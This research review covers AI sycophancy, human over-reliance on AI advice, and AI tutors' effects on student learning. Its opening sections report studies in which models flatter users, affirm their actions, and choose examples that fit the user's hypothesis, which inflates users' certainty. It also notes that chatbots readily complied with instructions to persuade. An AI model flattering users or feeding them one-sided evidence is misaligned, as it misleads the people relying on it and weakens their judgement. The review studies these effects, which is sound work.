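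AI models also tend to approve of users' conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an example described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

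Users may reward developers for sycophantic models. In experiments from the 2025 version of the same work, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. The ordinary version already flattered them, so perhaps people like moderate flattery but dislike more. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

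### What agreement does to certainty

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly logical user. In their model, the user states a hypothesis h\* and the system offers an example d. An impartial system draws d from the true process, p(d | true process), while a sycophantic one draws it as if the user's hypothesis were true, p(d | h\*). The user then applies Bayes' rule, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h), which raises the probability of the hypotheses that best fit the example. Because the sycophantic system chose its examples to fit h\*, a user who treats them as independent evidence becomes steadily more confident in h\*. Across many such users, the share who hold the true hypothesis does not change.

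They tested this on 557 online participants, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then saw a new sequence from the AI. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. Among participants who used ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those shown random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

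Of the participants who used a version of GPT-5.1 instructed to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. This suggests selective evidence does more damage than compliments. A manager who has learned to ignore "great question" may still miss that every example in the answer supports the same conclusion.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic AI's replies also mentioned the other person less often. A head teacher who asks a chatbot about a dispute with a parent is in much the same position as these participants.

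The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting earnings and sharing a payment with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning.

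Even so, talking to the chatbot moved people away from their first leaning. Among those who used it, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who decided alone. Errors on tasks with a correct answer also fell, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen. Conversation probably had these effects because even an agreeable chatbot brings up things people had overlooked. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap barely narrowed.

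These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a more candid one, Batista and Griffiths compared ordinary GPT-5.1 with impartial evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no advice. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than a frank one and still be better than none. The subject probably matters too, since a chatbot can add useful facts to an investment decision more easily than to a one-sided account of a quarrel.

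The effect on certainty is more worrying than the effect on choices. The ordinary chatbot made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more certain of their decisions, which was partly justified because their accuracy had improved. The more sycophantic one made them even more certain, although it reduced their errors by less. Someone who feels certain of a decision may not ask a colleague to review it.

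### From paid volunteers to people in office

None of these experiments involved persuading serving teachers, officials or officers, and research of that kind seems scarce at best. The champion debaters did the persuading, and the people they argued with were paid online participants who had little at stake and no colleagues to consult.

Expertise probably helps people resist a weak argument, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the 2026 debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But knowing a political issue fairly well is very different from having worked in a benefits office for twenty years. Expertise could even make sycophancy worse in one respect. If an agreeable chatbot helps mainly by mentioning what people have overlooked, a veteran who has overlooked little may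 get only agreement from it.

Professional wariness gives decision-makers some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the strongest warning about a chatbot's possible bias cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Knowing that the adviser is a machine may protect them less. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were.

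The persuasion experiments also gave the models a position to argue for, which AI assistants used by staff don't normally have. The experiments show what a vendor, lobbyist or hostile government could attempt, and the models may not refuse to help. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots complied with the instruction to persuade in every conversation. Sycophancy can begin without any plan to persuade, such as when an official types "I'm minded to refuse this, do you agree?", so it is probably more common in everyday work.

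Colleagues and formal duties may be the strongest protection, although these experiments did not test them. A policy official's draft may pass through lawyers, economists and a sceptical superior, any of whom can raise an objection the chatbot left out. This works only if they have time and form their own view before reading the AI's case. A duty officer alone at night with ten minutes to decide has professional training, but is otherwise much more like the online volunteer.

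## How over-reliance arises and how it is measured

A duty officer who changes a decision after reading an AI system's advice may be correcting a mistake or making one. Asking officers how much they trust the system does not show which, so researchers separately count how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Two rates and a sum

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
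|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each row of the table gives one rate. p₁ is the share of right advice that people follow, and p₀ is the share of wrong advice they follow. A perfect reviewer would have a p₁ of 1 and a p₀ of 0, while someone who approves everything would have 1 for both. The gap between the two rates measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong.

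For a yes-or-no decision, the two rates also determine how often the final answer is right. Suppose the system is right with frequency a. A person can reach the right answer by following right advice, which happens in a·p₁ of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − p₀) of them. So:

final accuracy = a·p₁ + (1 − a)(1 − p₀)

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants followed about 93% of the right advice they received and 80% of the wrong advice. If reviewers followed advice at those rates from a system that is right 95% of the time, then over 10,000 cases they would catch 100 of its 500 wrong answers and pass the other 400. They would also overturn 665 of its 9,500 right answers. Their decisions would be right in 8,935 cases, or 89.35%, whereas accepting every answer unread would give 95%.

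Review beats plain acceptance only if people catch more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − a)(1 − p₀) exceeds a(1 − p₁). For these reviewers, a must be below 0.20/0.27, or about 0.74. If the system were right 70% of the time, their review would raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. These reviewers overturn 6.65 right answers for each error they catch, so their work is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as an overturned right answer. That could well be true if a missed error stops an honest family's benefit and an overturned right answer leads to paying one doubtful claim. The calculation also leaves out legitimacy. Someone who loses a licence may reasonably want an official to have considered the case and to answer for the result, even if officials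 are right less often than the software.

Correlated errors are harder to allow for. A single p₀ is an average, and reviewers may also struggle with the cases the system gets wrong, so review would be weakest where it is most needed. People can also count the same evidence twice. In research that predates the spread of generative AI, described in an interview by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people treated their own judgement and an AI assessment as independent although the two overlapped. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. But a reviewer who has information the system lacks, such as a manager who has met the job candidate, may catch errors that rereading the advice would not reveal.

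### What the person thought first

The table also fails to account for what people would have decided without the advice. An official who has already decided to refuse a claim, and then sees the system wrongly recommend refusal, counts as over-reliant even though the advice did not change the decision.

The usual solution is to record people's answers before showing them the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who began with the wrong answer switched when the advice was right, and how often people who began with the right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and found that ten used measures of this kind, while another ten used the simpler table. Most of the experiments asked for a first answer, which makes the measurement cleaner but less realistic,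 since office software often displays its recommendation before anyone has formed a view. Another problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments relied on novices.

### Four in five wrong answers followed

Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, provide the most direct evidence on how people handle wrong advice from a language model. Participants solved seven short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

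In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant opened the chat on a little over half of the problems. People without access solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

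Several figures for the share of wrong advice followed are in circulation, mainly because the paper reports one for each condition:

| Experiment and condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds a problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

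Pooling the three studies gives a figure of 73.2%. All of these figures are shares of the problems on which people had opened the chat. The Study 1 figure would be about 42% as a share of every problem for which the assistant was set to be wrong, because people often never asked it.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments recorded people's answers but not how carefully they had thought about them. Some people who "followed" the assistant's wrong answer would have made the same mistake anyway, because it was the one people tend to reach unaided, and more than half of the answers given without AI were wrong. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with the bad advice, is a safer measure of the harm that advice did.

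Time pressure made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more deferential. With 30 seconds per problem, accuracy fell by 13 points when the assistant was available and 14 when it was not, while the share of wrong advice followed hardly changed. The pooled analysis is less reassuring, because hurried people rejected wrong advice and answered correctly only 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 13.8% of the time. That would mean they followed it 80% of the time, so the two analyses don't fully agree. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that earlier studies of other kinds of automation are also divided, with some finding more dependence under time pressure and others less.

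Rewards and feedback helped more. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others (42.3% vs. 20.0%) and also followed slightly more of the right advice. Because they received both rewards and feedback, the two effects cannot be separated.

An improvement of that size would make little difference to the worked example. Reviewers with these better rates would catch about 212 of the 500 errors but overturn 741 right answers. Their accuracy would be 89.7%, still below the 95% they would get by accepting every answer unread. The calculation is only illustrative, because Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and people might well respond differently to a system that is right 95% of the time.

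### Doctors and radiologists

Professionals follow wrong advice too. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

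Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors given the faulty set also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, 76.1% of the time compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not affect doctors' performance on those patients, the loss on the other three would be roughly twice the average.

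But the trial had no group working without AI. It therefore measures how much worse participants did with bad advice than with good advice. If the good advice helped, that gap is larger than the gap between bad advice and no advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

Experience gives some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment tested how people treat a supposed image-reading system, not a language model. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly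 when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A language model's fluent explanation may make professionals more deferential than a bare label does. The review calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

### More certainty, fewer admissions of ignorance

Advice can make people more accurate but worse at judging how accurate they are. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had online participants answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants could revise both after seeing the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Their overconfidence, measured as the average estimate minus the share of correct answers, was initially about 4 percentage points.

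Seeing the AI's input raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 points, but it raised confidence by more. Overconfidence doubled, to about 8 points, among people who saw only the answer, and nearly tripled, to about 12, among those who also saw how confident the model was. The effect came from people who had been unsure to begin with, whose accuracy improved most but whose confidence rose by far more than the improvement justified. This trade-off is good for someone who only has to choose an answer, but worse for an official who also has to decide how much money to commit or whether to ask for a second opinion.

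An unsure person can also decline to answer, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The result was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

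Across the conditions without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. Bad advice must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right, not just filled gaps in their knowledge. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

Paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one led people to ask the AI less often and get more answers right. When the payment rule was on screen at every question, people who could ask the AI for advice declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People who faced the same payments without AI declined 41% of the time. The film questions are trivial, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that is usually correct. But most office workers can also hold off on an answer. A caseworker, for example, can ask for another document or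 pass the file to a specialist. A ready answer on the screen may make those steps seem unnecessary.

### Why a better system gets less checking

Improving the system seems the obvious remedy, but people have less reason to check a system that is seldom wrong. A simplified calculation shows what follows. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability q, a missed error costs L, and each minute of checking costs c. Suppose also that the chance of an error surviving t minutes of checking is e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means that errors take longer to find. A sensible reviewer chooses the t that minimises the total cost:

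c·t + q·L·e^(−t/τ)

At the best choice of t, the share of cases that still contain an error is c·τ/L, which does not depend on the system's own error rate, q. But if q is below c·τ/L, the best choice is not to check at all.

Suppose two minutes of checking halves the remaining errors, and checking is worth doing only until 1% of cases are wrong. A system that errs in 8% of cases then gets six minutes of checking per case, and one that errs in 2% gets two minutes. Both end up with 1% of cases wrong, but the reviewer has caught seven-eighths of the worse system's errors and only half of the better system's. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts the same pattern for workers who judge the error rate correctly, although its tests used AI reviewers and did not cover that prediction. *Queue & AI* (2026) likewise finds that the best amount of review is zero when perceived risk is below a certain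 level, which rises when reviewers are busy.

Limited attention probably weakens human checking further. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the last few errors may take the most effort to find. People also seem to stay careful only briefly after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed work by AI agents that sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come between the failure and the defect, though these numbers are small. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident.

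The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that plausible inventions are harder to catch than obvious ones. Employers could pay people to stay alert, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School calculate that the pay required rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Staff may also lose skill. In *The Institutional Window*'s (2026) mathematical model, a more reliable system gives staff fewer failures to learn from, so they must handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent.

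Most of this is theory. The experimental evidence here is better for the opposite case, in which people rely less on a system after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people made diagrams with a generative AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

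Reviewers can check less without letting more errors through. In the worked example, the system is 95% accurate and 400 errors in 10,000 cases get past the reviewers. If accuracy rises to 99%, the system makes only 100 errors, so fewer get through even if the reviewers stop checking altogether. A small improvement is riskier because reduced checking can outweigh it. At 95.5% accuracy the system makes 450 errors, and if p₀ rises from 0.80 to 0.95 because reviewers have relaxed, about 428 get through.

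Institutions with good reviewers have the most to lose when checking stops. If their reviewers had been catching 80% of the original 500 errors, only 100 would have got through, the same number as with a 99% accurate system that nobody checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can also lead people who are bad at checking to hand over work they would have done better themselves.

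### When deferring is the sensible choice

It can be reasonable to follow a better adviser even when the adviser is wrong. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate, so p₁ equals p₀. If the system is right more than half the time, the accuracy formula then gives its best result when both rates are 1. Such a person should accept all the advice, and a p₀ of 100% would not be a sign of laziness. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

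Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors take this argument further in a *JAMA* essay, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which combining human and AI judgment improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. Similarly, in the worked example, the 665 right answers that people overturned do more damage than the 400 errors they missed, and some military experiments have also found too little trust in AI. However, much of the medical evidence comes from simulated patients, and one of the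 essay's four authors has investments in OpenAI.

The argument for deferring depends on knowing how accurate the system is on the kind of case at hand. A system that is right 95% of the time overall could be right in 99% of routine cases but only 60% of the unusual cases that make up the remaining tenth. Its accuracy on those unusual cases is below the 0.74 threshold, so even the mediocre reviewers in the example would improve on it. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected far more wrong advice when they were paid for accuracy and told after each problem whether they had been right. A caseworker may never hear that a refusal was mistaken, and so has little besides the system's general reputation to judge it by.

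Deferring can also be sensible for the reviewer and still leave the institution exposed to the system's errors. A ministry may have approved a system on the understanding that officials would catch its mistakes. If those officials reasonably conclude that checking is not worth their time, the ministry is relying on checks that no longer happen. It cannot tell this from the approval records, because when a system is nearly always right, an official who checks carefully and one who never looks would both approve nearly every recommendation.

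## What AI tutors do to students' learning

Even a correct answer from an AI tutor can reduce how much a student learns, because the person who set the problem already knew the answer and wanted the student to learn by working it out. In policy work, an official who accepts a correct answer without checking it usually loses nothing in that case. Researchers studying AI tutors therefore need to test what students can do without the AI, as well as count how often they follow right and wrong advice.

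### What practice does

*A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* argues that learners have to reconstruct what they are taught by connecting it to what they already understand, and that AI makes this effort easy to bypass. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, for example, a pupil has to remember that they may subtract 5 from both sides, decide to do that before dividing, and check that the result fits. They will need the same steps in an exam. A pupil who pastes the equation into a chatbot gets x = 5 and full marks for the homework without practising any of them.

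Pupils who get solutions from an AI tutor may not notice that they are learning less. Following a clear solution feels much like being able to produce one, and they never make the failed attempt that would have exposed the gap. But help can also keep a stuck pupil from giving up, and a chatbot will explain the same step as often as the pupil asks. The effect on learning depends largely on which part of the work the AI takes over.

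### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

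| Tool during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Unaided exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints prevented the harm, but exam scores did not improve even though practice scores more than doubled. Students who had used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

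The two tools probably differed in accuracy as well as hints, so the hints alone may not explain the results. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base sometimes gave flawed answers, which students copied without understanding. Some of the lost marks could therefore have come from practising mistakes.

A later set of experiments shows that correct answers can do harm too. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online. Some worked on fraction or reading problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and, for the fractions, the solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants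 could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Task | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

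The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that filter by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipping also shrank and could have been due to chance. The evidence that AI reduces persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers scores, although the reading experiment supports both.

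In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who had not used it. These groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the results may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

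Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually hard. People also lose the chance to find out what they can do unaided. If so, dependence could grow, because each shortcut would make the next more attractive. But they tested everyone immediately after a single short session, and skipping a few fraction problems at that point doesn't show a lasting habit.

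### Ten years of mathematics homework

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term changes in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. If students were using chatbots to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared.

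It did fall over eleven quarters, with a relative drop of 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change. Separate records from a college placement test showed an 11.6% drop when students took the test unsupervised and none when they were supervised.

Supervised placement tests also showed signs of weaker learning. On questions that the software assigned at random, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the plausible range is wide, from 2% to 44%. For a student who would once have got 80% right, a 25% fall in the odds, from four to one to three to one, means getting 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the change as a drop from about 80% to 60%, but that would be a fall of more than 60% in the odds.

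The odds of a correct answer on unsupervised tests rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. The rise is strong evidence that students consult chatbots during unsupervised tests, but the fall could have a separate cause. Students whose reading suffered during the pandemic might do worse on word problems but not on graphs. AI still seems the more likely explanation, because the change in study habits began after ChatGPT's release and was largest among older students, who do more work unsupervised. However, the researchers never observed anyone using AI, and their data on study times and test results came from different students.

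### Students who learned more

An ordinary chatbot that doesn't withhold answers can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did.

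Students who had been allowed to use AI got 63.0% of the questions right on an unaided test straight afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. The gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. These students rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, but on average their estimates of how much AI had changed their test scores were close to the measured gain.

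The AI seems to have helped by taking over some of the drafting. Both groups spent the same total time learning, but the group with AI spent 12% less of it writing and 10% more reading and searching. Users who mostly worked with the AI, for example by asking it to explain concepts, tended to write better essays alone a week later. Those who mostly had it do the writing lost all the improvement the AI had given their first essays. As in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, students chose how to use the AI.

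The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the first test had only five questions and the second ten. Students with AI also broke the rules more often on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. Stronger students tended to benefit more, so the same access could widen gaps in a class.

Purpose-built tutors have produced some larger gains. In a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues, 194 physics students took one lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another from an AI tutor, in random order. They learned roughly twice as much from the AI tutor, as measured by an immediate test (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*, 2026), and did so in less time (*When AI performs, what remains?*, 2026). Unlike a bare chatbot, the tutor had step-by-step solutions in its instructions to keep its explanations accurate (Burns,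 *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, 2026).

Human supervision was closest in a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform opened a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, which had instructions to guide pupils to find their own mistakes. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most two characters changed, and a later review of their edits found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts.

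Pupils who had chatted with supervised LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who saw only a pre-written hint. The lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, but the lead over pre-written hints is clear. When tutors rewrote LearnLM's drafts, they most often did so to adjust the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience.

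AI tutors can apparently teach well without anyone vetting their messages. In *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at Handshake AI tested an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The 2,383 participants had an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or unrelated educational videos. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, and almost exactly as much as those with human tutors. The evidence that AI tutors matched human tutors was strong for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal questions alone.

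In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested four weeks of revision with Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, in English schools. Pupils who used Medly scored 13.95 out of 35, and those who revised with resources they chose themselves scored 11.39. The result is provisional because nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group.

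### Hint-giving tutors in ordinary lessons

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 test of an AI tutor that withholds answers, involving more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee. All the pupils spent a mathematics lesson on the same practice software, which had videos and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen half also had the tutor. When a pupil asked for help starting a problem, the tutor showed two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception, and the pupil had to choose between them. If the pupil made a mistake, the tutor led them through the solution in stages.

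A random half of the pupils also had to answer three problems in a row correctly before moving on. The researchers hoped this would give them a reason to understand the AI's help, since anyone who used it just to get past one problem would soon face another.

Among pupils under that rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to return to a correct answer, so they reached fewer questions. A week later, without help, they answered 40.2% of questions on the first exercise correctly, against 37.0% for pupils who had used the same software without AI. If the tutor had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time.

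This was also the most favourable comparison available. The experiment's analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), emphasised comparing each pupil's results on topics they had practised with their results on topics they had not. On that measure, the estimate of the tutor's benefit was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The delayed test had only four questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

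Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Teachers should probably not assume that a pupil who has "mastered" a topic on the screen will remember it.

A tutor that withholds answers also has to get pupils to use it. Oreopoulos and Low spent two school years studying Khanmigo, a tutor built into the Khan Academy practice site, in 18 middle schools in one county. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used it during daily support sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

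The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation has since redesigned it to start automatically.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the AI withheld | Human role | Timing of unaided test | Result |
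|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nothing | None in the chat | After practice | 17% below no AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Answers | Teachers contributed to its design | After practice | Level with no AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | None in the chat | Immediate | 6 to 17 points below no AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Nothing | Invigilators only | Immediate, then a week later | 6.7, then 5.1 points above no AI |
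| Harvard physics | Direct answers | Solutions written into its instructions | Immediate | About twice the gain of a class |
| LearnLM team and Eedi | Direct answers | Tutor vetted every message | Start of next topic | 5.5 points above human tutors, uncertain |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Direct answers | Teachers present but gave no mathematics help | A week later | 3.1 points above same software, uncertain |
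| Oreopoulos and Low | Direct answers | Staff-led sessions | Each term | Similar to practice without AI |

The surest lesson is that students' scores while using an AI tutor are a very poor measure of what they have learned, as the Turkish results show. A school that judges a product by students' marks on the product's own exercises could easily buy one that does most of their work for them.

The best-supported explanation for the split in unaided results is whether the AI does the work the student needs to practise. The Turkish experiment supports this most directly, because it randomly assigned similar students to different versions of one model. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), an evidence review by a company that sells AI to schools, likewise warns that general-purpose chatbots without limits on giving answers can harm critical thinking. But withholding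 answers is not necessary for a gain, since the Middlebury students gained without it, and it does not guarantee one, since the Khanmigo pupils showed no gain.

Learning may depend more on how closely the task the AI takes over matches the later test. In Turkey and in the fraction experiments, the AI solved the same kind of problem that students later faced alone. At Middlebury, it drafted parts of an essay, while the knowledge test covered facts and concepts that students could use the saved time to read about. This explanation fits the results well, but nobody has yet run a trial that deliberately varies how closely the task and test match.

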